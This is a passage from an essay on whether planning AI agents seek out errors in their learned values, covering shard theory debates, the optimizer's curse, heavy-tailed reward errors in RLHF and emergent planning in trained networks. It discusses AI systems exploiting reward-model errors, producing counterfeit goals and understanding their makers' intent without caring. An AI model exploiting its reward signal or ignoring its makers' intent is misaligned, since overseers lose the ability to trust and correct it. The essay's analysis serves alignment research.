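The person who replied to the uploading story went on to discuss diamonds and never said whether the life-saver should have thought of uploading. The view does easily explain why a life-saver wouldn't seek a pill that would make them falsely believe they had saved a thousand people. If they foresee that the pill will save nobody, they won't look for ways to get it. The same reasoning would discourage them from reading only enthusiastic articles about freezing, since that would probably inflate their estimate of the odds.

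But suppose the life-saver considers spending the evening on a fair-minded study of freezing and uploading. Its world model predicts that this could lead to the freezing plan. If the life-saver counts an upload as a life and gives the plan a 5% chance of working, the plan beats the conventional rescue, so the study looks very worthwhile. Reflection then encourages the line of thought that leads to the surprising plan. This can happen because Turner's four steps check whether the agent's present values favour a predicted outcome, not whether the outcome resembles anything from training.

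A reader of Turner's essay asked what happens if the diamond shard judges an outcome differently from us. The answer was that the agent becomes more likely to choose the plan, other things being equal, just as it would if the judgements agreed. Shah's almost-value-child is in the same position when he signs up for another impossible course. He isn't fooling himself, and his low grades give him no reason to stop.

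Turner denies that such an agent is searching for errors. He says that if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child isn't looking for ways their tastes differ. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, objected that the result may still look like an exploit to the programmer. Either way, an agent that sincerely counts an outcome as a success has no motive to avoid it.

The argument that training would keep a plan from coming to mind at all is plausible for fake diamonds but weaker for uploading. Someone who wants to save lives will read about why people die and what anyone is doing to prevent it, and may well come across the companies that freeze heads without searching for loopholes or high scores. An agent that investigates diamonds can also learn from a chemist how to tell a diamond from a fake, whereas no expert can settle whether an upload is alive. One of Turner's critics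 used this example, saying that an AI trained to value humans might end up with strong opinions either way on whether uploading is death. The critic thought the difficulty came from the vagueness of the value itself, not from adversarial inputs.

The life-saver might still worry that approving of uploading is a mistake. Vivek Hebbar, in a comment Turner discusses, proposed that an agent's current judgements could be attempts to approximate some ideal standard. Such an agent could suspect that its approval was wrong by that standard, even if it couldn't say why. Turner doesn't think people have such a standard behind their shards. On his account, any reluctance must come from other shards, such as respect for the dead or a distrust of plans that sound too good to be true. If these are strong, the life-saver may refuse to fund the freezers. A life-saver who regards uploads as living people,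 and in whom these shards are weak, has only the ordinary grounds for refusing, such as poor odds or a better use for the money.

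## The view that the surprising plan may be faithful to the value

The commenter called the uploading plan a hack, and the person who replied argued that reflective agents don't go looking for hacks. A third view is that the plan may not be a hack. A hack meets one standard while failing another that matters more, so anyone who calls the plan a hack has to say where the second standard comes from. If the life-saver has estimated the odds honestly and sincerely regards uploads as living people, the plan may meet every standard the life-saver has. Once freezers and scanners exist, caring about lives may simply lead to this plan.

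### Byrnes's objection to Turner

Turner claimed that reflective agents try to avoid adversarial inputs to their own values. Steven Byrnes replied that the agent itself decides what counts as adversarial. The agent may see a clever idea in what its programmer regards as an exploit.

Byrnes imagined wanting an AI to make diamonds, as he understands the word, and compared two designs. In the one Turner favours, the AI values diamonds directly, as the AI understands them. In the one Turner rejects, a separate grader scores plans and the AI does whatever raises the score, so it pursues diamonds as the grader understands them. Either understanding can differ from the programmer's, and when it does, the programmer sees an AI exploiting a loophole. The AI in the first design, however, sees only a wonderful new way to make lots of diamonds. Byrnes concluded that both designs have the same problem,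 and that the first looks free of conflict only because it is easy to forget about the programmer.

He also suspected that Turner was really objecting to crude graders, which are never updated, can't mark a plan down for seeming sketchy, and have to judge an enormous range of plans. A grader made of a billion remembered patterns could probably lose a few and still work, much as the candy lover still values candy after losing one small rule.

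After they talked more, Turner wrote that his own unclear writing had caused the apparent disagreement. In December 2022 he added a clarification to an earlier essay. He had no objection to an agent that merely uses a grader, as someone does when he thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. He objected only to an agent that pursues the grader's output as its main or only goal, such as someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

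This settles what Turner meant, but the programmer and the AI can still disagree about diamonds. Turner wrote that something could quite possibly still go wrong if value-child became superintelligent, because the values of such an agent matter a great deal. He only denied that the cause would be a search for errors. A note in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* records someone's suggestion that an agent can't be looking for errors in its own shard because, from its perspective, the shard has none, but that a human might still see the agent as looking for differences between the shard and what humans want. Turner thought this needed more argument. If an AI wanted paperclips and people wanted love, he expected its plans to be bad for people, but mainly because it would take power away from them.

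### Three judges of a plan

A plan can be called a hack from the standpoint of the process that shaped the agent, the people who wanted something from the agent, or the agent itself. Evolution and training have no opinions, so a "failure" in the first column below means only that the process would not have favoured the outcome if it had come up.

| Plan | Shaping process | People who wanted something | The agent |
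|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading | Failure for evolution, since uploads have no genes | Divided over whether an upload is a survivor | Success, if it counts uploads as alive |
| Fake diamonds | Failure, if the trainers can spot a fake | Failure | Success |
| Self-deception | Failure, unless rewards depend on what the agent believes | Failure | Failure, at the time of planning |

The first two columns can differ. If the trainers couldn't tell Liemonds from diamonds, they would reward both, and training would favour an outcome they didn't want. A human life-saver has no trainers in this sense, but does have parents and teachers who hoped for a certain kind of person, and perhaps donors who thought they were paying for lifeboats. The people whose heads are frozen also have a stake. Those who signed up presumably regard it as a rescue, but those whose relatives arranged it might not.

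The agent itself objects before acting only in the self-deception case. An agent that prefers Liemonds, or is content with counterfeit money, could read the whole table, agree with every entry and carry on.

On the third view, a plan can be faithful to the agent's value even if it isn't what we wanted from the agent. This doesn't imply that the agent's verdict should prevail, since everyone else may have good reason to fear that value.

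### Causing an end and saying what it is

Most planning is about what would cause a result, as when the life-saver wants a child out of the river and works out that a rope would help. But sometimes a person has an end and doesn't yet know what would count as achieving it. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, David Wiggins (1975) gave the example of someone who wants an interesting holiday and has to decide what that would be for them before they can usefully look up train times. Aurel Kolnai (1962) had argued in *Deliberation is of Ends* that people reason about their ends as well as their means. *Specificationism* is the view that some practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more definite.

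An agent that adopts the uploading plan to save lives has to judge whether freezing will work. If it counts the emulation as a rescue, it also decides part of what "saving a life" means, which the value had left open.

Even a very simple goal leaves open what counts as achieving it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, considers an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The goal doesn't settle whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, which couldn't hold any real paper, or paperclips in a computer simulation. The question about simulated paperclips is very like the one about uploads. The answers also affect the AI's plans. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the AI has a reason to leave some paper in the world, and some people to use the paperclips.

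Henry Richardson (1990), in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*, proposed conditions for one norm to specify another. Whatever satisfies the specific norm must also satisfy the general one, and the specific norm must add relevant detail, such as how, when or for whom. "Save lives by teaching children in this town to swim" specifies "save lives". "Save lives by uploading people" specifies it only if uploading people saves their lives, which is the point in dispute, so Richardson's conditions can't show that the plan is faithful to the value. Specifying an end under these conditions normally narrows it, but critics of uploading will say that the life-saver has widened it. The life-saver can answer that the value never settled whether uploads count, and that excluding them would also be a decision.

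Petersen describes a problem, which he traces to David Hume, with the idea that an agent could make such a decision for a reason. If an agent changes its final goal because the goal fell short of some standard, then that standard was apparently its real final goal. If it had no such standard, the change was arbitrary, and the agent didn't learn anything. Either way, it seems impossible to learn a final goal. Yet people seem to do it. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, most readers think he has improved, and saying that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it doesn't explain much.

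Specificationists answer that the agent can use coherence as its standard. Coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. The agent looks for the version of its end that fits best with its other ends and its beliefs about the world, and it may revise any of them. Petersen's simplest example of incoherence is a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres.

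The life-saver can apply this to *w*, the worth of an upload compared with an ordinary life saved. Suppose the life-saver thinks that a patient whose mind has gone forever has lost what mattered most, even if the body lives on. That judgment fits well with a high *w*. But if the life-saver would also switch off an uploaded person to save electricity, that fits very badly with a *w* of 1, and the life-saver has to revise either that willingness or the value of *w*.

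### What could make one extension right

Past use of a word can't always settle whether it applies to a new case, as the philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained in *Verifiability* (1945). In his example, someone says that there is a cat next door, and the creature then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle whether the creature is still a cat, because nobody ever needed to settle that. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over small heaps, whereas "cat" causes no such trouble in daily life but could if a strange enough animal appeared. A more exact definition can reduce vagueness, but no definition can anticipate every possible circumstance. Similarly, "saving a life" was clear enough for a rescue at the riverside, but that use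 doesn't settle whether uploading someone's mind counts.

Saul Kripke (1982), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, raised a more radical doubt. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past sums fit both rules. The person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle which rule they meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and knowing what someone will say doesn't establish what they ought to say.

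The life-saver's past rescues likewise fit every value of *w* and far stranger rules, such as one that counts living people until 2040 and oil portraits after that. If nothing in the past excludes such rules, the word "faithful" has no meaning here, because any extension of the life-saver's value seems as good as any other.

The best reply is that this argument would prove far too much. The next child to fall into the river isn't among the past cases either, so if past cases must settle everything, the life-saver has no more reason to count that child than to count a portrait. Hardly anyone could plan even a day by that standard. The next child may count because of a mind with plans and friends, or because of a living body, and we can look for the same feature in the upload. A portrait has neither, while an upload would lack a living body but might have the mind. This reply leaves a few serious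 candidates for what the value covers, but it doesn't pick one. It also relies on some rules being more natural than others, which an artificial agent might see differently.

To choose between the remaining candidates, the agent could ask why it cares about saving lives. Uploading someone counts as saving a life if the agent cares because people go on enjoying their friends and finishing their projects, provided that the upload really has experiences, but not if the agent cares out of respect for living organisms.

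Reasons of this kind can also count against staying with what is familiar. Conitzer imagines humans who devote themselves to looking after ants. They do their immediate tasks well but never develop a theory of infectious disease, so when a terrible disease strikes the colony, they don't know what to do. These humans seem to fail the ants by being unadventurous. However, medicine would have been a new means of helping ordinary ants, so the story doesn't support counting something new as an ant.

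An agent that reasons from purposes can also go too far, because it chooses how abstractly to describe the purpose. The reader who sent value-child to a tropical island worried that an AI might decide that its concern for humans, taken together with its other shards, served some higher purpose that didn't need humans. One sensible test is whether the agent still cares about the cases its value originally covered. The freezing plan passes, since the life-saver would still pull a child out of the river while pursuing it. A life-saver who no longer saw any point in rescuing the child would have replaced the original value with a different one.

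An extension also looks doubtful if the agent can already foresee rejecting it on later reflection. Petersen discusses Hortense, whom Sharon Street based on an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to consider hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen takes this conflict as a sign that her plans are incoherent. A life-saver who expected to be equally horrified on the day of the first upload would have a similar reason to reconsider.

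A plan can affect the reflection that is supposed to assess it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device that brings about the outcome a user chooses, with a button to press if they regret it.

The device works by avoiding any future in which somebody presses the button. In the essay's example, a burning beam kills the user just as they start to reach for the button, so nobody presses it and the device's condition is met. Uploading has a milder version of this problem. Once the emulations are running, they will presumably say that they are alive, but a faithful copy of a person's speech would include that claim whether or not the emulation felt anything. The life-saver therefore has to do much of its reflecting before it uploads anyone.

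Kripke read Wittgenstein as making other people's agreement the standard for whether someone is following a rule correctly. On this account, no fact about an isolated person makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, but a community that adds together can correct a member who says 5. Communities have extended "life" and "death" to new cases before. After ventilators allowed hearts to keep beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, a Harvard committee proposed in 1968 that doctors treat irreversible coma as death, and many countries later adopted some version of the idea. No such agreement exists about uploads, and philosophers remain divided on them. A persuasive agent could also produce the agreement it wanted, and agreement can guide only an agent that cares what other people think.

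### Knowing what the makers meant

The agent that makes Liemonds could learn from any jeweller that people don't count them as diamonds. It would then know what its makers meant, but it might have no more reason to stop than before.

Richard Loosemore argued that an AI too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be confused about everything else as well, and so would never become powerful enough to be dangerous. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI safety, answered with a story about a genie. Someone wishes for their values to be fulfilled, and the result is a heap of ashes. The person reasons that the genie can't have been too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to grant it or cruel enough to spoil it. Bensinger pointed out that the genie may have known exactly what the person meant and not cared. Likewise, an agent's world model can contain its makers' intention in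 perfect detail without that intention having any effect on its value function.

Bensinger objects to the obvious remedy of telling the AI to do what its makers mean, because they have to write that instruction into an early version of the AI, which doesn't yet understand them well. If they tell it to become friendly once it is clever enough, they must also give it criteria for recognising friendliness, and their own understanding of friendliness is imperfect. If one criterion is slightly wrong, the AI will already be using it to decide what to become by the time it is clever enough to see the mistake. It could then rewrite itself to match what the makers wanted, but its reason for doing so would have to come from the values it already has.

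One critic objected that Bensinger assumes that programmers write an AI's goal by hand, which isn't true of language models, and that "doesn't care" should be "might not care". That correction seems fair, because training an AI on examples may teach it to care about its makers' intentions. But Bensinger's distinction still holds, because an AI can also learn to predict what people want without learning to want it.

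A more ambitious reply is that the right kind of understanding would bring caring with it. The argument, from a post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015), is that superintelligences can reliably benefit creatures like us only if they understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and to feel pleasure or distress. They would then have to be rational agents, and if Immanuel Kant was right, the values of rational agents converge. The convergence might start with knowledge, which every rational agent wants because it helps with any goal.

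This gives the agent that makes Liemonds a reason to study chemistry, as its makers would, but not to use it for their purposes. Petersen hopes that coherent reasoning will lead superintelligences towards ethics, but admits that coherence alone may not be enough. He cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Such a person might understand suffering very well and still want more of it.

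Suppose, though, that the makers succeed in building an AI that wants to save lives in whatever sense they intended. They trained it on drownings and heart attacks and never thought about uploads. Their intention then has an open texture too, and it may not settle whether uploading someone saves their life, however well the AI understands them. The AI would at least have a reason to ask them before it acted on the plan.

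## Whether planning seeks out the errors in a value

An AI that asks its makers about uploading has already thought of it. The first two views differ on whether a planner comes up with the idea by searching for high scores. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter and the person who replied misunderstood each other at first because they had different machines in mind. They then named the machines and discussed them one at a time.

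| Design | What chooses the action | What the choice optimises | How an error in the value gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | A search through predicted futures | The value network's score | The search visits an overrated outcome |
| Exponential sampling | A random draw that favours high scores | The score, more strictly at low temperatures | An overrated history has a better chance in the draw |
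| Actor trained by a critic | Habits the actor learned from the critic's scores | Nothing explicit, though training optimised the critic's score | The critic overrated something the actor met in training |
| Policy trained on reward | Habits the policy learned from rewards | Nothing explicit, though training optimised the reward | There is no separate value, but the reward may contain errors |

### Four designs

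Tree search is the clearest case, since both sides accepted that the commenter's tree-search program optimises its value network's score. But the program can't follow every branch, so it concentrates on actions that a second network proposes. If an outcome that the value network overrates lies at the end of a sequence the second network ranks very low, the search never scores it. More computing time weakens this protection, because the search goes further down the unpromising branches.

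The commenter also proposed a design that plans in a single step. A history, *h*, is a complete course of events, including what the agent does, and *U*(*h*) is the score the agent gives it. The agent draws one history at random, with probability

*P*(*h*) = exp(*U*(*h*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*U*(*h*′)/*T*),

and takes whatever action that history contains. The sum runs over all possible histories, *h*′, and makes the probabilities add up to one. *T* is a temperature, by analogy with physics. At a very high temperature the agent picks almost at random, and near zero it almost always picks the history with the highest score.

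The person who replied agreed that an agent like this would need a value function without exploitable errors, but doubted that anyone could build such an agent. To weigh one history, it would have to know the scores of all the others, and there are far too many to go through. The commenter answered that if the world model is a web of simple dependencies without loops, a standard method called belief propagation gets the right probabilities without listing the histories. A neural network could also learn to approximate the draw. It would miss some overrated histories, but the commenter saw no reason for it to miss these more often than other histories, and expected that an agent with a better world model would find more good plans and more bad ones.

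They disagreed most about an actor trained by a critic. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

In the commenter's example, a critic that overrates blue diamonds produces an actor that paints its diamonds blue. The person who replied pointed out that the actor responds to features that came before good scores in training, and doesn't test its plans on a copy of the critic. If the actor never made counterfeit money in training, no score reinforced counterfeiting, however highly the critic would have rated the result.

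Both of these can be true. Two critics might give the same scores to everything the actor does in training and differ only about counterfeit money. If the actor learns only from those scores, the two critics will train identical actors, so an error about counterfeit money can't affect the actor. But the error about blue had many chances to shape the actor, because there were blue diamonds in training. Paint is a new way to get something the actor already likes.

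In some actor-critic programs, the actor gets a little more information about the critic. These programs calculate which small change to an action would raise the critic's score and adjust the actor in that direction, so the actor learns something about actions slightly different from those it has tried. The commenter stressed how much information about the critic these adjustments carry. But going from a diamond mine to a Liemond factory would take more than a small change.

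Uploading seems closer to the paint example than to the counterfeit money example. Every person the life-saver saw rescued had a mind, with friends and plans. If the life-saver learned to respond to such minds, it would already have been drawn to uploading before anyone mentioned freezing people. The commenter would call this an error, like the critic's fondness for blue. On the third view, such minds may be what the life-saver cared about all along.

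A policy trained directly on reward has no critic. It tries something, receives a reward and becomes more or less likely to do the same again. The commenter thought this design could still go wrong but was less exposed to the problem. The commenter also thought it was too weak to matter. A reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which steps led to it, so learning is slow, and the commenter knew of no impressive agent that had learned purely this way.

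That was in early 2023. The company DeepSeek has since trained R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering, using a method that has no critic and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. The person who replied had also suggested that a policy could learn mental actions, such as running its world model forward to predict what would happen. A policy that did this and compared the results would contain a planner that nobody had designed.

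### A million diamonds and ten fakes

An example shows how much the method of choosing matters. Suppose an agent could bring about a million histories in which it makes diamonds, each scoring 10, and ten in which it makes fakes, each scoring 30. The temperature is 1.

With exponential sampling, the diamond histories have a total weight of 1,000,000 × e^10 and the fakes 10 × e^30. There are 100,000 times as many diamond histories, but each fake weighs e^20 (about 485 million) times as much. The fakes therefore outweigh the diamond histories by about 4,850 to 1, and the agent picks a fake about 99.98% of the time.

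Now suppose the agent draws histories uniformly at random. A single draw gives a fake about 0.001% of the time. If the agent draws 10,000 histories and takes the one with the highest score, it picks a fake whenever the batch contains one, which happens about 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095). The agent would need about 69,000 draws for an even chance of picking a fake, and about 850,000 to pick one as often as exponential sampling does.

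The two methods also respond differently to the size of the error:

| Score of each fake | Exponential sampling at *T* = 1 | Best of 10,000 uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.003% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 99.98% | 9.5% |

When the agent takes the best of a batch, only the order of the scores matters, so a fake that beats a diamond by one point is as dangerous as one that beats it by twenty. Small errors barely affect exponential sampling, but it offers no protection against large ones. A higher temperature would make it robust to larger errors, but also less likely to pick good plans over mediocre ones.

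The person who replied had the second method in mind when comparing planning to picking the best of 10,000 computer-generated faces with a flawed detector. The commenter answered that 10,000 isn't very many. Choosing from 10,000 options takes about 13 yes-or-no questions, or 13 bits (the commenter said 14). A bad picture that turns up once in 100,000 draws takes nearly 17 bits to find, so most batches of 10,000 don't contain one. The commenter thought filtering would be safe as long as it applied fewer bits than it takes to find a bad picture. Filtering several times might make the method somewhat more useful, and bad pictures might be rare enough for it to be fine in practice.

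Fakes may well be that rare, because a program that has learned to draw faces doesn't choose uniformly from all possible pictures. Suppose an agent, given its experience, thinks of a fake only once in a billion ideas. If it takes the best of 10,000 ideas, it picks a fake about 0.001% of the time, which most people would accept. But exponential sampling can start from the same experience, by multiplying each history's weight by the chance that the agent would think of it. The odds of picking a fake are then 485 million to a billion, so the agent still picks one about a third of the time.

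So good habits of thought give much more protection to an agent that only uses scores to filter its ideas than to one that lets the scores change which ideas it is likely to have. The commenter made the same distinction about training. If developers reward the picture program for high detector scores as well as for realism, it will learn to draw the meaningless patterns that fool the detector. Developers would then be filtering pictures from a program already trained to get high detector scores, and the argument from faces would no longer apply.

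### How far the best-looking plan falls short

In the diamond example, only the fakes had the wrong score, but real estimates are usually all a little off. Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) showed that, because of these errors, someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so the estimate minus the true value is at least as large for A as for B. B's estimate is right on average, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the errors. A's estimate is therefore either right or too high on average.

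The size of the overestimate depends on the number of options. Suppose the options are all equally good, and each estimate has an independent error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures from Smith and Winkler in which the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. The same calculation gives about 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from ten options to 1,000 only about doubles the excess, so with errors like these an agent could search very widely before its highest estimate became absurd.

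The excess also shrinks when the options differ in quality. With three options whose true values are one unit apart, it averages 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of two units, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. The original paper gave much smaller excesses of 0.22 and 0.05, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced these to a mistake in their simulation in a later correction.

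Errors that the options share don't add to the curse. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate will be too high 75% of the time, and the chooser will pick an option with a high estimate. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen one is too high only half the time, and right on average. Two plans for freezing heads both depend on the odds that uploading ever arrives, so choosing between them doesn't make an error about those odds any worse. Choosing between freezers and lifeboats does, because lifeboats don't depend on uploading.

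If all the options are equally good, the chooser loses nothing by taking the one with the highest estimate, though it gets less than it expected. Overestimates do harm when some estimates are much noisier than others.

Suppose an agent estimates the values of 100 familiar plans and 100 surprising ones, and its errors have a standard deviation of one for the familiar plans and three for the surprising plans. Suppose also that every familiar plan is really worth zero and every surprising plan is worth minus three. The best-looking familiar plan will score about 2.5. The best-looking surprising plan will score about 4.5, because the largest overestimate in its group is about 7.5. The agent will usually choose the surprising plan and end up three units worse off. This happens even though the agent isn't looking for errors, because it picks the highest score and knows less about surprising plans.

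The remedy is to trust noisy estimates less. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian statistics to combine each estimate with what the chooser believed beforehand, and they prove that this removes the bias. Suppose the chooser believes that plans are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of one. A familiar plan that scores 2.5 then drops to 1.25, while a surprising one that scores 7.5 drops to 0.75, so the chooser picks the familiar plan. Ben-Haim asks where the chooser would get these prior beliefs. A company can look at how its past projects turned out, but nobody has a record of past uploads.

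The remedy also requires the agent to treat its own scores as estimates of something. The life-saver can do this with the odds that uploading will work, because they concern a matter of fact and later events might show them to be too high. It is much harder to do with *w*, the worth of an upload compared with an ordinary life saved. If the life-saver values uploads as much as other lives, there is no true figure for *w* to match, so the life-saver won't later be disappointed to find it set *w* too high. The same is true of the agent that makes Liemonds. The curse applies to it only if the "true" values are someone else's, such as the trainers', and in that case the trainers are disappointed, not the agent.

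### Heavy tails

The figures above assume that errors follow a bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. A quantity has *heavy tails* if the chance of exceeding a given level falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. Wealth has heavy tails, unlike height. If two people's heights add up to 4.2 metres, both people are probably tall. If their combined wealth is ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it.

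In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how heavy-tailed errors affect an agent that selects for high scores. They write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* is the error. In one of their models, the agent picks at random among options that score above a threshold, much as a quantilizer picks at random from a top fraction of plans. Suppose *X* and *V* are independent. If *X* has heavy tails and those of *V* are sufficiently lighter, then as the threshold rises, the average true value falls back to what it would be without selection, because the enormous scores come from enormous errors. If the tails of *X* are light enough and *V* has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit.

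Their main concern was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to make language models behave as people want. Developers fit a *reward model* to people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to earn high rewards. To limit the damage from errors in the reward model, they penalise the language model for departing from its original behaviour. The ideal result of this training is the original behaviour with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. This is the commenter's sampling formula, with the language model's original behaviour as the starting point.

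The penalty depends on KL divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far one set of probabilities is from another. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards under the original behaviour have heavy tails, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above *x* falls as 1/*x*³. A policy could behave normally 99.9% of the time and otherwise give answers that score above a million. Its average reward would be above 1,000, but its divergence would be only about 0.03 nats, so the penalty would be tiny. If the rewards followed a bell curve instead, a policy that did the same would have a divergence of about 500 million nats.

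This shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. They consider the problem more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, because the model can then raise its reward most efficiently by making its rare bad answers more extreme. Capping the reward would prevent this, but could distort the goal when extremes matter. For example, capped rewards would not penalize a share-trading program any further for making its biggest losses even bigger.

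They also tested two open reward models, a small one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Rewards for 16,000 passages written by another language model roughly followed a bell curve. The small model's rewards for random strings of text did too, but Starling's were harder to classify. They then searched for the strings that Starling would score highest. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for so much divergence. A better search might find higher-scoring strings, since there are more than 10^2000 possibilities.

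If errors are independent of true value, these light tails mean that training hard against a reward model should not make answers worse. But in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that training too hard against small reward models made a language model's answers worse by the true standard, an effect they called *overoptimisation*. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true value. The answers that a reward model overrates most may have features that people dislike.

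The paper gives an example in which errors do harm only because they depend on true value. True value follows a bell curve around zero, and the score is exactly right for any option worth more than 1 or less than −1. The options in between have errors that are light-tailed and average zero. As the score threshold rises, nearly every option above it is one of these middling options with a large error. The paper says that the average true value of the options above the threshold tends to 0. It should tend to 1, because the best middling options need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold. Either way, the average stops rising, whereas it would have kept rising if the errors had been of the same kind but independent of true value.

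The errors from a mistaken *w* are far from independent. If the life-saver overvalues each upload by half a life, it overrates a plan for ten uploads by 5 lives and a plan for a billion uploads by 500 million. The highest-scoring plans will then tend to have the largest errors, and a small mistake multiplied by many uploads can produce these errors without extreme bad luck.

### Planning inside trained networks

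Training may produce a planner even in an agent designed without one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a neural network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network had no built-in world model or search procedure. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

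The researchers first trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square, one type of probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and another did the same for the agent's own movements. These probes were much more accurate than probes that saw only the board, which suggests that the network itself had computed what the agent would do.

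Across the whole board, these predictions form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network sometimes replaces an obvious but blocked route with a longer one. Making the agent stand still for five moves before starting made the routes more accurate. The agent developed the ability to benefit from extra thinking time during training, along with the internal routes.

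The best evidence comes from changing the agent's plans. The team built levels with a long path to the boxes and a short one, which the agent normally takes. When they added patterns from the probes to the agent's internal activity, it solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which network layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% for random patterns of similar strength. They also tried to make it push a box along a longer route, and succeeded in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

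The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from individual examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

Language models can plan too, at least a few words ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model finished a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted a new planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only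 about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

This makes it hard to keep exempting language models, as the commenter did, on the grounds that they only predict text and have no planner. The poems are evidence against the claim that they have no planner. The claim that they only predict text was already doubtful, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to earn high scores from a reward model, and it is more doubtful now that developers train models such as R1 by rewarding correct answers. But choosing a rhyme in advance is very different from searching for whatever a reward model overrates.

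The content of these plans seems to support the person who replied. The Sokoban network plans routes for boxes, and Claude plans to end on a particular word. Neither study found a plan to get a high score. But the Sokoban probes could detect only what the researchers had trained them to detect, and in that game a plan to put boxes on targets is also a plan to score highly. The two views predict the same behaviour until an agent meets something that it overrates and has never pursued.

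### An experiment

The person who replied made a testable prediction that an agent might accept a Liemond if someone handed it one but wouldn't look for a way to make them. Suppose a network freely explores a simple game world before any rewards begin, and learns that a furnace makes glass and a kiln makes pots. Researchers then remove the furnace, the kiln, and all the glass and pots, and reward the network for collecting diamonds until it does so reliably.

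Next, they leave pieces of glass and pots lying around and record which ones the agent picks up. Some agents will probably treat glass like diamond and ignore the pots. The researchers then take a fresh copy of each of these agents, which has had no chance to learn from picking up glass, give it back the furnace and the kiln, and record what it makes. The number of pots it makes shows how often it would use new equipment just out of curiosity. Probes like those in the Sokoban study could check that the agent still knows what the furnace produces, because if it has forgotten, its choices won't show what it wants.

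If agents plan by seeking high scores, those that pick up glass should also make it, far more often than they make pots, and more thinking time should widen the difference. If they plan only for the goals that training reinforced, they should pick up glass when they find it but not use the furnace. The researchers could then alter the network's internal activity so that it no longer assigns glass a high value. If the agent stops making glass, that high value was the reason it used the furnace.

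The same test should include a tree-search program, which ought to use the furnace as soon as its search reaches that far. It should also include networks of several sizes, because the commenter's claim was about capable planners, and a small network that ignores the furnace would prove little. Most importantly, the test should measure whether the gap between what agents accept and what they set out to make closes as they get better at planning.

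## What human moral reasoning rules out

Psychologists have measured a similar gap in people between the options that come to mind and the ones they choose. Both sides of the LessWrong discussion appealed to how people plan. The commenter stressed that uploading can occur to someone unprompted, while the person who replied stressed that people rarely look for whatever would score highest. Experiments can test both claims by measuring separately whether people think of a plan and whether they approve of it.

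### Which options come to mind

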